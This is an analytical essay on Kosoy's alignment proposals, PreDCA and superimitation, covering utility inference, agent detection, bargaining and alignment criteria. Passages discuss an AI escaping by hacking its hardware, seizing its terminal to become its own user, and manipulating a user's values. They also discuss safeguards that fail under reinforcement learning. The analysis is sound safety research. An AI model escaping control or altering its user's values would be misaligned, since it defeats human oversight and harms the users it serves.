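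In 2022 Kosoy argued that PreDCA would handle these attacks the same way as malign hypotheses. If an attack requires the AI to choose a harmful program, some malign hypothesis must have led it to do so, and the AI would discard that hypothesis before it could do damage. The argument doesn't cover a program that the AI runs for a good reason but that turns out to be dangerous.

Her reply to Soto covered that case too. She assumed that the AI's core computing unit, which is separate from the computer it runs programs on, is too weak to carry out an attack by itself. Harm would then come only as a side effect of the programs the AI chooses to run, and designers can give the AI a suitable prior about such effects. For example, the prior could imply that the vast majority of programs won't hack the computer. The prior must make the AI cautious enough to take real dangers into account, but not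 so cautious that it runs nothing.

Suppose running a useful program gains 5 points and an escape loses 10 million. If the AI's beliefs allow the chance of an escape to be as high as one in a million, the expected loss in the worst case is 10 points, so the AI won't run the program. If they allow at most one in a billion, the worst-case expected loss is 0.01 points, so the AI runs it. But if the true chance is one in a million, the second AI is overconfident and has an average net loss of 5 points per run. Kosoy hopes there is a workable prior between these extremes, and expects it to be easier to find if engineers make the computer more secure.

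Even if few programs in general are harmful, harm may be more common among the programs an AI actually runs, because the AI looks for programs that do well, and a program might do well by exploiting the hardware. Kosoy suggests randomising the precise code that the AI runs, and connects this with quantilization, in which an agent chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. If one program in a billion is harmful, choosing at random from the best 1 per cent raises the chance of picking a harmful one to at most one in ten million. With the values above, the expected loss is no more than 1 point, so it is still worthwhile for the AI to run a program worth 5.

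The AI loses some ability this way, because it no longer runs the best program it has found. Kosoy expects that shaping the prior to allow for side effects might have its own downside. She leaves open whether that downside is small or whether somebody could prove a large one is unavoidable.

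## The 2023 proposal: pursuing the user's goals better than the user can

An AI that only copied its user would be no more capable than she is, even if it had accurate beliefs and secure hardware. The 2023 version of the proposal is named after superimitation, Kosoy's term for the step meant to overcome this limit. In superimitation, an agent called the imitator receives the policy of another agent, the original, and pursues the original's goals significantly better than the original does.

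Suppose the programmer spends her evenings looking for a treatment for her mother's rare illness. A plain imitator would read the same journals and overlook the same papers. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and then acts on it, might do slightly better. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that researchers in that field usually aim only to match the demonstrator's behaviour, or to improve on it by making it less noisy. Such a system might search as she does on her best evenings. A superimitator should find the treatment, if there is one, by methods she would never have thought of.

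### The case for plain imitation

Plain imitation is attractive because nobody has to work out what the person wants. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) argues for it, starting with a thought experiment. If somebody scanned a woman's brain and ran a copy of it on a fast computer, the copy would be more capable than she is and would probably still care about her, at least a little. It also argues that building a smarter agent aligned with a typical person is very hard unless the agent contains an emulation of that person. An AI that tried to infer the person's values would keep consulting its model of them, and the model would need more and more detail until it was a full emulation. If this is right, successful superimitation would be a roundabout form of imitation.

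Nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, so the essay proposes training the copy instead. A learning system would predict a person's actions from recordings of her brain. The latest recordings might reveal what she had already decided, so engineers would supply older and older ones as training went on. They would also start from an untrained network rather than a large language model, so the result probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person, even if the other precautions fell short.

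The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky compares the learner to an alien actress, and argues that an actress who can predict what somebody will do must be smarter than that person. Suppose the programmer is about to say one of a million sentences, each with some probability. A simulation of her brain produces one sentence per run, so estimating all the probabilities would take many millions of runs. Training that rewards accurate probabilities may therefore favour a mind that is cleverer than the programmer and models her from the outside. The essay accepts this argument, but replies that it does not apply when the data make the person's next action nearly certain, which is the purpose of the brain recordings. One run of the simulation then gives the right prediction, and the cleverer mind has no advantage.

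If the programmer's next sentence depended on an email she was about to receive, the learner would also have to model whoever was writing to her. The essay calls this the biggest obstacle to the plan and suggests that training would have to take place in a very carefully constructed environment.

Even a perfect copy might not be very powerful. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy describes a scenario she calls an imitation plateau. A large enough learner could contain a full model of one human mind, though not of the whole world, so copying a mind may be easier than building general intelligence directly. A learner could then reach roughly human level without having the methods to go much further. Engineers could speed up the copy, remove some noise from its behaviour, or simulate the person on a good day, but they would have no easy way to make it far more intelligent.

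Developers make language models more capable by training a text predictor further with reinforcement learning. A common safeguard penalises the trained system for departing from the original predictor. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this safeguard becomes unreliable when the predictor is a Bayesian imitation of a trustworthy person. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictor gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't rule them out. If it gives one of these actions a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for choosing it is only about 10 bits, which a large enough reward will outweigh. Superimitation doesn't use this safeguard, because it isn't meant to keep the AI close to the user's behaviour. As a result, no such penalty restrains the AI if it infers the wrong goal.

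The uploading essay's author accepts that imitation has a significant alignment tax, meaning the ability an AI loses by being aligned. One reader imagined a company that used only human copies competing against one that built minds from scratch, with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven. The author replied that regulators might shut the second company down, or that the copies might learn to improve themselves safely. Kosoy thinks superimitation would lose much less ability, because the AI works directly towards goals in the world, without going through predictions of a human or restricting itself to plans people understand. She allows that some ability may still be lost, for example because the AI needs to be cautious about irreversible mistakes.

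A deeper disagreement concerns how complicated a person's values are. In the discussion of the essay, its author suggests that they are perhaps as complex as the person's whole mind, so evaluating them exactly would more or less require running that mind. Kosoy's agency measure, however, gives a high score only to goals that are much shorter than the behaviour they explain. If the programmer's program takes 1,000 bits and her true goal takes 950, the true goal can score at most about 50. A crude 50-bit goal that she serves fairly well would easily score higher. The essay's author concedes that some people, such as very committed utilitarians, have values dominated by something much simpler than their minds, but says even they usually care a bit more about themselves and those close to them. Superimitation would work best for people with simple values, which imitation does not require.

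### How the imitator could do better

The better someone pursues a goal, the more precisely her behaviour reveals it. Kosoy presumes that an observer could infer the goal more or less perfectly only in the limit of an infinite agency score. But an agent with an infinite score already pursues its goal as well as possible, so the imitator could not do better. Real people have finite scores, so errors in inferring their goals might cancel out whatever the imitator gained by pursuing those goals more effectively.

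For example, suppose the best future the programmer could have is worth 100 by her own values, and she would achieve 70 without the AI. The AI infers a goal that leaves out something worth 35 to her, such as time alone. If it achieves everything else but sacrifices that, the result is worth 65, which is less than she would have achieved without its help.

Kosoy's solution is to give the imitator an advantage the original lacks. Then even if the original did as well as anyone could in her position, which would reveal her goal, the imitator could still do better. For example, a chess player who always finds the best move anyone could find in a minute is clearly trying to win, but an equally good player with an hour for each move will usually beat her.

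#### More actions and observations

The simplest advantage is a larger choice of actions and a larger range of observations. Let A and O be the original's sets of possible actions and observations, and let A′ and O′ be the imitator's. A map f translates each action in A′ into one in A, and a map g translates each observation in O′ into one in O. Every action and observation of the original's has at least one counterpart among the imitator's. If u is the original's utility function, the imitator maximises

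u′(a′₁, o′₁, a′₂, o′₂, …) = u(f(a′₁), g(o′₁), f(a′₂), g(o′₂), …)

A robot might have a dozen ways of opening a door, some much quicker than the programmer's, and f would translate all of them as "open the door".

This goes wrong when the programmer values an experience. Suppose she loves watching the sunset. The robot points its camera at the horizon, g translates the image into what she would have seen, and u′ increases. The robot therefore watches sunsets itself, even if she never sees one. Kosoy notes that an AI having the apparent experience of a person enjoying themselves is very different from the person having it.

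#### Acting alongside the original

In another arrangement, the programmer and the imitator act in parallel. The imitator sees her actions and observations as well as its own, and it maximises her utility function. This resembles cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a machine share a goal that only the human knows at first, except that here the imitator knows her full policy in advance.

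She now sees the sunset herself. But if her utility function depends only on what she observes, a perfect image of a sunset is worth as much as a real one. Kosoy calls this arrangement an experience machine, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that could give people any experiences they wanted. It is also unclear how to build an imitator that sees everything the programmer sees and does.

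Both arrangements go wrong because they define the programmer's values in terms of actions and observations. People also care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria, to use one of Kosoy's examples. One workaround is to replace the true number with the number the programmer would expect from her observations, but then a convincing forged report that malaria had disappeared would be worth as much to the AI as a cure.

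Kosoy hopes to solve this with a better account of what values refer to. Her physicalist theory offers one, because its utility functions depend on which programs the universe runs. If the programmer values healthy children, and children are programs, a forged report doesn't help, since it doesn't cause those programs to run.

Even if this were solved, the AI's only advantages would be better senses and more ways to act. Kosoy finds that disappointing and warns that the system might be very uncompetitive. She wants the AI to have superhuman "cognitive power" as well.

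#### More computing power

The option she prefers uses metacognitive agents, which can run programs internally. The imitator has better computing hardware than the original, so it can run programs faster and perhaps run some that the original can't.

Suppose the programmer is planning a round trip through 12 cities and wants the shortest route. There are 11!/2, or 19,958,400, possible routes. She works out the lengths of 20 of them on paper and takes the shortest. Her calculations show what she wants, and her slow hardware explains why she didn't find the best route. An imitator with the same goal could compare all the routes in a few seconds. Mathematically, its computer is just another channel for actions and observations, but Kosoy considers this a better model of being more intelligent.

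This advantage is harder to analyse. Kosoy expects the mathematical analysis to be mainly about a limit in which both agents can run every computation. The imitator has no advantage in that limit, so any useful result must describe how much faster the imitator approaches it than the original does.

More computing power also does not correct a mistaken goal. If the AI has concluded from the programmer's late bookings that she enjoys booking late, a faster computer will only help it find tickets that go on sale an hour before departure.

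### Finding the agents in a universe

Superimitation assumes that the AI has the original's policy, but no engineer could write down the programmer's policy. Watching her shows what she does but not what she would have done in other circumstances. It is also unclear which events count as her inputs and outputs. They might be the light on her retinas and the contractions of her muscles, or electrical potentials at the surface of her brain, or those at the surface of the cortex alone. Her inner monologue might also count. Even if the engineers chose muscle contractions and attached sensors to the muscles, the AI might conclude that it should track the sensors instead.

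*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes an agent detector. The bridge transform of Kosoy and Appel finds which programs are running if a given hypothesis about the universe is true, and ADAM identifies which of those programs are agents. Together they should turn any such hypothesis into a list of the agents in that universe.

A program has an output for every input, including those it never receives, so the detector supplies what the programmer would have done. The question about sensors also becomes easier, because a sensor on a muscle only passes on a signal. That takes a very short program, and a policy can't score much more than its own length. The programmer's program runs in her body whether or not anyone attaches a sensor to it.

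Different boundaries around the programmer pick out different programs, and the detector would compare their scores. A boundary around a single neuron would pick out a program too simple to score highly. A boundary that is too wide is harder to rule out. If it included the programmer's desk lamp, the lamp's flickering would make her program longer without changing how well she pursued her goals, so her score would stay about the same. The detector would need another reason to exclude the lamp, such as a preference for shorter programs. Kosoy says she doesn't know where the boundaries would fall for real people, and would like to combine the theory with brain science once the theory is much more mature.

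A reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised the opposite worry, that some very agentic programs may get a low score because a powerful search procedure can be short. If an AI consists of a 100-bit search procedure and a 50-bit goal, its program is about 150 bits long, so its score for that goal can't be much above 100, however well it achieves it. A detector that ignored everything below 500 would miss it. This would have been a serious flaw in PreDCA, which needed to recognise hostile agents. It matters less in the 2023 version, where the detector mainly has to find the user, whose brain isn't a short program.

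### Picking out the user

The detector's list would be very long and might include other AIs, animals, aliens, people who died centuries ago, and agents the AI could later create. PreDCA used causal cones to look for the user among the AI's precursors. The 2023 version needs only the tight causal loop between the programmer and the newly started AI while she is alone in a room with it. She sees every character it prints, and a camera shows it much of what she does.

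To find the loop, the AI uses the theory's account of causation between programs, in which the result of one computation can determine whether another runs. If the universe runs the programmer's program on the input "hello" when the AI prints "hello", and on a different input when the AI prints "goodbye", the AI affects her. Her reply in turn determines which input the AI's program runs on, so she also affects the AI, which completes the loop.

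The engineers also have to decide how agentic something must be to count as a user. Suppose a fly lands on the screen. It reacts to the changing light, and the camera records it taking off, so it too has a short loop with the AI. If the fly's agency score is 40 and the programmer's is 780, a threshold of 200 leaves her as the only user. With a threshold of 30, the true hypothesis contains two users, and with a threshold of 800 it contains none, so the AI discards it in both cases.

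*The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), by the same author as the uploading essay, doubts that anyone can define a user this precisely. It names Kosoy's proposal among attempts to write down the alignment target and challenges readers to write a formula for their favourite human. A shortcut such as "the agent with access to this terminal" may not match what the designers meant, because the machine could seize the terminal and become its own user.

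The causal loop does better than the terminal here, since nothing the AI does later can change who was in the room when it started. But the author's broader objection is that it is unclear what "agent" should mean, because people aren't perfectly rational, and that any exact definition may contain an unnoticed philosophical mistake. If the definition identified the wrong program in the room, the AI would keep serving that program no matter how capable the AI became.

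#### Why only the past counts

The AI uses the same account of causation to find the moment when it first affects the programmer. It superimitates only the programmer as she was before that moment, so, as in PreDCA, it gains nothing by changing her.

Stopping the record there loses less information than one might expect, because her program at that moment already determines what she would do in any later situation, including how she would change her mind after reading a persuasive book. The program doesn't cover changes that replace it, such as those a brain injury might cause. Several programs may be equivalent, and Kosoy suggests the AI could choose between them by description length.

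The 2023 version assumes a single user. Kosoy leaves the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader, but speculates that it may not be necessary. An AI working for the programmer might arrange cooperation between everyone who could have affected its creation, because agents who reason similarly can expect each other to reach the same decision and so do better by cooperating. Without such cooperation, nothing in the specification would protect the interests of the colleague who maintains the server unless the programmer cared about them.

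### The full specification

Put together, the specification has a basic version, which consists of the first four steps, and two further steps that improve how it combines the values of different possible users:

1. For each hypothesis in the prior, find all the agents and identify the user.
2. Discard the hypothesis if it has no user or more than one.
3. In each remaining hypothesis, infer the user's utility function.
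4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the prior, using the utility function of each hypothesis's own user.
5. Infer each possible user's prior as well.
6. Carry out Nash bargaining between all the possible users, with the policy from step 4 as the fallback.

Suppose that two hypotheses survive step 2. Under *Woodland*, which has a weight of 0.7, the programmer mainly values wild forest. Under *Music*, with a weight of 0.3, she mainly values concerts. The AI has a piece of land and four possible plans for it:

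| Plan | Value to the forest lover | Value to the music lover |
|---|---|---|
| Forest only | 10 | 0 |
| Forest with a small hall | 8 | 6 |
| Hall with a large garden | 6 | 8 |
| Hall only | 0 | 10 |

If the AI can't find out which hypothesis is true, it has to use the same plan under both. The forest with a small hall has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, which is higher than 7 for the forest alone and 6.6 for the hall with a garden.

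If the AI will find out whether *Woodland* or *Music* is correct before it builds anything, its policy can specify a different plan for each case. Step 4 then selects the forest alone under *Woodland* and the hall alone under *Music*, which gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10.

Kosoy adds the bargaining because the policy from step 4 doesn't facilitate acausal trade. This is cooperation between agents who can't communicate or affect each other, but who can each work out what the other would agree to. Here the trading partners are the two possible users. A physicalist utility function applies to any universe, so the forest lover can care about what the AI would do with the land if *Music* were true. Suppose that each possible user's own prior gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis in which she is the user and 0.4 to the other. The two possible users then value the policies as follows:

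| Plan under *Woodland* | Plan under *Music* | Forest lover expects | Music lover expects | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest only | Hall only | 6 | 6 | 0 (fallback) |
| Forest with a small hall | Hall with a large garden | 7.2 | 7.2 | 1.44 |
| Forest with a small hall | Forest with a small hall | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Forest only | Hall with a large garden | 8.4 | 4.8 | None, since the music lover loses |

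The forest lover's 7.2, for instance, is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6. No other combination of plans has a product above 1.44, so the AI builds a small hall in the forest if *Woodland* is true, and a hall with a large garden if *Music* is true. Each possible user gives up 2 points in the universe where the AI works for her and gains 6 in the other.

The example also shows why step 5 is necessary. If each possible user cared only about the universe where she is the user, the fallback would already give both of them the maximum of 10, and they would have nothing to trade. More generally, the policy from step 4 would maximise a weighted sum of the users' utilities, so no other policy could make one of them better off without making another worse off. Bargaining can help only because each user judges the AI's policy by her own beliefs about all the universes.

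The AI's own weights of 0.7 and 0.3 don't affect this bargain, which would be the same if the AI were almost certain of *Woodland* and gave *Music* a weight of one in a million. The forest lover's protection comes from her own prior. If she also thought *Music* that unlikely, she would lose about 2 points from the trade and gain almost nothing, so she would do better with the fallback.

Like PreDCA's steps, these six steps define the quantity the AI should maximise, not an algorithm for maximising it. Kosoy expects researchers will need substantial further progress on the theory of agents before they can begin to describe a practical algorithm for approximating the maximum.

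### What changed between the versions

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* introduces physicalist superimitation as a new name for PreDCA, but Kosoy had changed much of the design since first proposing it in 2022:

| | PreDCA as first proposed, 2022 | Physicalist superimitation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI serves | Its human precursors, or the one closest to it | The one agent in a tight causal loop with it early on |
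| How it sorts agents | A rough classifier for humans and hostile agents | An agency threshold and the loop |
| Which hypotheses it discards | Those with a hostile precursor | Those without exactly one user |
| What it infers | Utility functions, with beliefs taken as given | Utility functions, and beliefs too for the bargaining |
| Why it outperforms the user | No explicit model | An advantage, preferably in computing power |
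| How it combines values | Left open, with voting as one option | Expected utility, then Nash bargaining |
| Why it gains nothing by altering the user | The user must be a precursor | It imitates only her past |

The 2023 version drops the classifier and states explicitly that the AI needs some advantage over its user, a problem that PreDCA did not emphasize.

The later name, computational superimitation, follows the renaming of the theory. The main known improvement since 2023 is also to the theory, and concerns the monotonicity principle. An AI bound by that principle could not fully share a programmer's preference that nobody simulate a mind in agony. Kosoy described this as by far the biggest issue with the theory, and therefore with the proposal. The conservative bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction, and Kosoy calls the solution seemingly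 satisfactory. She does not appear to have published a new specification under the new name, so the six steps from 2023 remain the fullest statement of what the AI would do.

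## Whether a person has values that can be inferred

Every version of the proposal has the AI infer its user's utility function, which assumes the user has one. Kosoy writes that she often hears the objection that people don't. They choose inconsistently, want incompatible things at once, and want different things as they get older. If no utility function describes the user, the AI will still find the one with the highest score and pursue it very capably, even though it isn't the user's.

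This objection goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's, which accepts that a person has a reward function but denies that behaviour can reveal it. It also applies well beyond Kosoy's work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes the assumption that human behaviour approximately maximises a utility function from the assumption that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, and argues that alignment research should stop treating preferences as basic. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) reports growing doubt among philosophers that aligning an AI with people's preferences is enough to align it with their values.

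### Inconsistent choices

The economist Maurice Allais devised an example of inconsistent choices. People are first offered a choice between £1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. When then offered a choice between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, many of the same people take the chance of £5 million. If getting nothing is worth 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(£1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(£5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both.

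In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy finds this kind of evidence deeply unconvincing. She suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour doesn't replicate. Her main point is that people recognise such behaviour as irrational and act differently once they learn about it, unless the stakes are too small to bother. She therefore attributes it to limited computing power or information, to errors that would vanish in the right limit, or to noise that isn't part of a person's thinking.

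The statistician Leonard Savage fits this description. He proved one of the standard theorems in favour of expected utility, made the inconsistent pair of choices when Allais posed the problem to him, and later corrected himself. Allais doesn't fit, because he understood the inconsistency and still thought the choices reasonable. Kosoy's reply is a real argument, but it depends on an empirical claim about how many people would side with Savage after thinking it over. Even for those who would, the AI has to work out which of the two choices was the mistake.

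Paul Christiano made a similar point in a discussion with Kosoy some years before PreDCA. He agreed that rational agents may eventually settle into behaviour that fits a utility function, but said that to assume they had already done so was to avoid the difficulty. He preferred to predict what people would conclude after long reflection and use those conclusions.

Kosoy answered with an example about medicine. A patient wants whichever pill works, begins 90 per cent sure that it is the homeopathic one, and hears that a controlled trial favours the conventional one. When rushed, the patient doesn't see how the trial bears on the choice and takes the homeopathic pill. Given time to think, the patient works out that the trial is a reliable guide and takes the conventional pill. Even if the patient is nearly always rushed, an observer who knows the whole policy can infer that the patient wants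 a cure, because a fondness for homeopathy wouldn't explain the switch.

Kosoy still uses this model of people. In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, she called it wildly unrealistic to treat humans as perfect agents with perfect knowledge, and said she models them as agents who learn, perhaps imperfectly. But she told Christiano that she had no complete answer to whether such a model fits human rationality, or to the worry that inferring beliefs and goals together could cause overfitting.

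### What the question presupposes

Kosoy's second argument doesn't depend on psychology. Alignment is a normative problem, she writes, so anyone who asks whether an AI is safe or good, or which design to choose, is already treating people as having more or less well-defined values. She compares this to speaking of the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers do without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

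The argument works against a critic who thinks people have no values, but it is weaker against one who thinks their values take some other form. The programmer might care about her mother's health, her promises and her colleagues without any fixed rate of exchange between them, and she could still call an AI misaligned if it made her break a promise. The comparison with the sun also makes the problem look smaller than it is. Astronomers can use any of several conventions about the sun's outer gas because the choice hardly affects the centre of mass they calculate. But two utility functions that describe the programmer about equally well could lead a powerful AI to create very different futures.

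The usual case for utility functions rests on coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose preferences between gambles obey a few plausible conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Kosoy treats the theorems as evidence rather than proof. She gives more weight to the success of fields built on expected utility, such as control theory and game theory, and asks critics for a demonstrably better alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. Her argument is a bet on which line of research will be productive. It has some support from her own departures from the standard theory, such as planning for the worst case and Nash bargaining, which she says can all be rewritten in terms of expected utility.

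### What values are about

The alignment researcher Abram Demski has proposed an alternative to utility functions. He argues that even a perfectly coherent agent need not assign a number to every complete description of the universe, so his case against them doesn't rely on human irrationality.

One of his reasons is that an agent whose values are defined over the fundamental units of physics would have to redefine them whenever its physics changed. The other is that such an agent would have to be able to compute its utility function, which rules out some preferences that seem to make sense. A computable utility function has to be continuous, which means that some finite stretch of history must settle its value to any desired precision. If the programmer wanted her grandmother's language never to die out, such a function couldn't capture that preference, because no finite stretch of history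 can settle whether a language will survive forever.

Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which an agent assigns desirabilities to propositions and never has to evaluate a complete world. The desirabilities have to be consistent with the agent's probabilities. For example, suppose the programmer gives "schools teach the language" a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of 8, and gives "families speak it only at home" a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 4. If the two can't both be true, the desirability of "one or the other" has to be their probability-weighted average, (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4 = 7.

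Kosoy reviewed the argument and agreed that the problem about physics is real. She thought that Jeffrey–Bolker offered at best a hint of a solution, because it still needed a language for the propositions and an account of how evidence changes their desirability. Her own theory keeps the utility function and defines it over computations. When she wrote the review, her main reservation about her theory was the monotonicity principle, which the conservative bridge transform has since made unnecessary. She also thinks a utility function can use whatever concepts the agent has. Someone who cares about people has some model of what a person is, though perhaps an imprecise one, and physics only adds detail about how people work.

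She was less impressed by the computability problem. She doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and gave an example that is just as hard for Demski's framework. Applied to the programmer's wish, her example is that someone picks a computer program at random, and the language dies out on the day the program halts, if it ever does. Anyone could simulate this process day by day. But the probability that a random program halts is Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute, so the programmer couldn't calculate how desirable the situation is.

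Discontinuous utility functions can also leave an agent with no best policy. If publishing a dictionary on day n is worth 1 − 1/n and never publishing is worth 0, it is always better to wait another day. Demski was willing to give up the idea of a best policy and settle for a limit on the agent's losses, to avoid ruling out any preference a person might have.

He also raised the problem of people who see the world in more than one way, such as someone who sometimes thinks like a classical economist and sometimes like a hippie. Reconciling the values in the two outlooks would take philosophical work that might never end. Kosoy saw no reason why a mathematical theory should do that work. She said that people have only semi-coherent preferences, and that it would be better to model these as changing over time and have the AI learn how they change.

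Kosoy has the stronger technical argument, since her example shows that the alternative doesn't make uncomputable values easy to handle. She concedes more in her answer about the two outlooks. The 2023 specification infers one utility function for each possible user, and ADAM considers only computable ones. It could approximate the wish about the language by giving less weight to each later century, which may be harmless. But it has no step for learning how a person's preferences change.

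### Several drives in one person

Kosoy also considers that a person may consist of several agents, or of a series of agents with different preferences over time. Someone might prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. She replies that the framework may need extending, but that the problem may also resolve without any change to it, because agents that reason similarly enough to cooperate may behave as one.

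A mathematical result she worked out in the discussion with Christiano supports this. Suppose a committee always chooses a policy that nobody could improve for one member without making it worse for another. If the members can also randomise between policies, their choice maximises some weighted sum of their utility functions. An observer could then treat the committee as a single agent with that sum as its goal.

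The weighted sum can fail once the AI has more options than the person had. Suppose that one of the programmer's drives wants company and another wants quiet. Each cell gives the value to the first drive and then to the second:

| | All company | A balance | All quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she can arrange | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| What the AI can arrange | 20, 0 | 11, 11 | 0, 20 |

She chooses the balance, which is consistent with any weight on company between one third and two thirds. Suppose the AI picks a weight of 0.6. With her options, the balance is worth 4 and all company is worth 3.6, so the AI's model predicts her choice correctly. With the AI's options, the balance is worth 11 and all company is worth 12, so the AI fills her life with people and leaves her no quiet. Nash bargaining between the drives would have chosen the balance in both cases. Kosoy noticed that Nash bargaining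 over a small set of options doesn't carry over to a larger one, and wasn't sure whether this was a serious flaw.

Christiano doubted the starting point, because hardly any real committee has reached an efficient compromise. A person may not have reached one either. The programmer who resolves on Sunday to book her tickets, and then forgets, is not obviously carrying out a deal between her Sunday self and her Monday self. This kind of cooperation also needs agents that reason, and a craving may not be such an agent.

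Kosoy offers the idea only as a possibility. She starts with the simplest model, which treats a person as one agent, and would give it up only when researchers understand it well and can see it is inadequate. She doesn't think philosophical argument can settle the matter, and would rather develop the theory and compare it with intuition and cognitive science. This is a reasonable way to do research, but until someone makes the comparison, the objection about conflicting drives has no answer.

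### Values from before the launch

The AI uses the values the programmer had before it first affected her, so that it gains nothing by changing her values. Suppose she doesn't want children at that time, but ten years later she has a daughter for whom she would give up almost anything. Whether the AI takes account of her devotion to her daughter depends on what changed.

It may have been a belief. Perhaps she cared most about her research and thought that parents had to give theirs up. If she later learned that they don't, her values haven't changed. The AI has had the right goal all along, and with better evidence it might have corrected her sooner. Kosoy has suggested treating the results of reflection similarly. If someone would settle an open question about what their values imply, given enough time to think, the AI should count that answer now.

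It may instead have been a value. Perhaps she knew all the facts about parenthood and had no interest in it, then came to love her daughter in a way that none of her earlier aims required. Some people in alignment deny that a person's most basic values ever change like this. They think those values stay fixed and include values about how the person's other values should change. On this view, the programmer would always have valued devotion to anyone who depended on her, but would have had no occasion to show it.

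Kosoy's method could detect such a value, because the programmer's program already determines how she would respond to a daughter. But the method would attribute the value to her only if including it raised the score. Suppose that "research first" takes 50 bits to describe, and that a 700-bit policy would achieve this goal as well as she does. The score is then 700 − 50 = 650. "Research first, unless there is a child" takes 60 bits to describe. If matching her on that goal takes a 720-bit policy, the score rises to 660. But if parenthood is such a small part of the futures she considers likely that a 705-bit policy is enough, the score falls to 645, and the AI would treat her love for her daughter as an error.

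Having a child can also change the brain through hormones. If the programmer's program is defined so that hormones are not among its inputs, a programmer who becomes a mother is partly a different program, and her wishes as a mother count only as far as she cared about them before the change.

A goal that allows for changes in the programmer's wishes brings back some of the danger that the rule was meant to remove. If she wants her future wishes satisfied, whatever they turn out to be, the AI can succeed by making her want things that are easy to provide. To protect her, the inferred goal has to allow some changes, such as coming to love a daughter, and exclude others, such as those caused by a drug or a skilful campaign of persuasion.

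Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves* also discusses the decision to become a parent, and treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self makes the decisions but must take the others' values into account, though it may give its own a bit more weight. By this standard, an AI that serves only the programmer's earlier self is unfair to the later ones, unless the earlier self wanted them to have a say.

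Soto raised the same worry about humanity as a whole. He expected a user to want to leave many decisions to future people, but thought that present values would still permanently shape the future under PreDCA. Kosoy replied that she didn't consider such lock-in a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that she wants her current preferences satisfied, and that these can include the long-term flourishing of humanity. This position is consistent, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the user's character. A programmer who was certain of all her opinions at launch might leave no room for anyone, including herself, to disagree later.

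### One user and everyone else

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the single user a simplifying assumption, but the assumption is hard to drop. Several people can't be joint users, even if they are in the same room, because the AI discards any hypothesis with more than one user. If they send a representative, the AI serves the representative's values, and the others depend on those values including keeping promises to them.

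A version for groups would have to specify who belongs to the group and how to combine their values. Kosoy instead leaves cooperation to the AI. Suppose two programmers at rival companies are equally likely to launch first. If each builds an AI that serves only her, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0, so each expects 5. If each builds an AI that serves both of them, each gets 8 whoever wins. Two programmers who expect to reason alike will therefore both build AIs that serve them both.

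The result depends on how much power each programmer has. If one is 95 per cent likely to launch first, she expects 9.5 from an AI that serves only her, and has no selfish reason to accept 8. Her rival would have to accept a smaller share. People with no influence over any AI project have nothing to offer in such a deal, and neither do animals. Future generations could take part only if their actions somehow bear on the choices people make now. All these groups would depend on the user's goodwill. The specification also doesn't determine who the user is, which may matter more to everyone else than anything the AI infers afterwards.

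## What an alignment proof would have to show, and what is still missing

Proving that an AI is aligned with its user requires an exact definition of alignment. Kosoy proposes one, which she calls Criterion A, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Under this criterion, an AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the expected value of the user's utility function, calculated with the user's own beliefs.

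One way to write this is as an inequality. Let u be the user's utility function, and let E be the expectation according to her beliefs when the AI starts. A policy π meets the criterion to within ε if, for every other policy π′ that the AI could follow,

E[u | the AI follows π] ≥ E[u | the AI follows π′] − ε

A proof would start from stated assumptions about the AI, the user and their surroundings, and derive a small ε. How small it needs to be depends on the stakes. If the best future is worth 100 to the programmer and a catastrophe is worth 0, an ε of 1 still allows a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Kosoy hasn't specified how good the approximation must be.

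Kosoy doesn't expect a proof to give certainty. Like a proof in cryptography, it would reduce the question of whether an AI is safe to whether the proof's assumptions hold. A provably secure protocol doesn't protect somebody who uses their birthday as a password. In an online discussion, she said she would be convinced that an AI was aligned by a lot of detailed mathematical theory, with its assumptions checked by computational experiments and by sciences such as physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology.

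### Why the AI should use the user's beliefs

The criterion judges an AI by the beliefs of a user who knows less than the AI does, which may seem odd. Kosoy justifies this by considering the user's choice of which AI to run. The user can compare the candidates only by her own beliefs, so it is rational to choose one that meets the criterion. She still benefits from the AI's greater knowledge, because the AI starts from her beliefs and then takes in evidence that she doesn't have.

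Suppose the programmer's mother has either a genetic illness or an infection, and the programmer thinks the genetic illness is 60 per cent likely. The right treatment is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0. A test identifies the illness correctly 90 per cent of the time, but only an AI can run it.

| Who chooses the treatment | Value the programmer expects |
|---|---|
| The programmer, without the test | 6 |
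| An AI that starts from her beliefs and runs the test | 9 |
| An AI that starts 99 per cent sure of an infection and runs the test | 4 |

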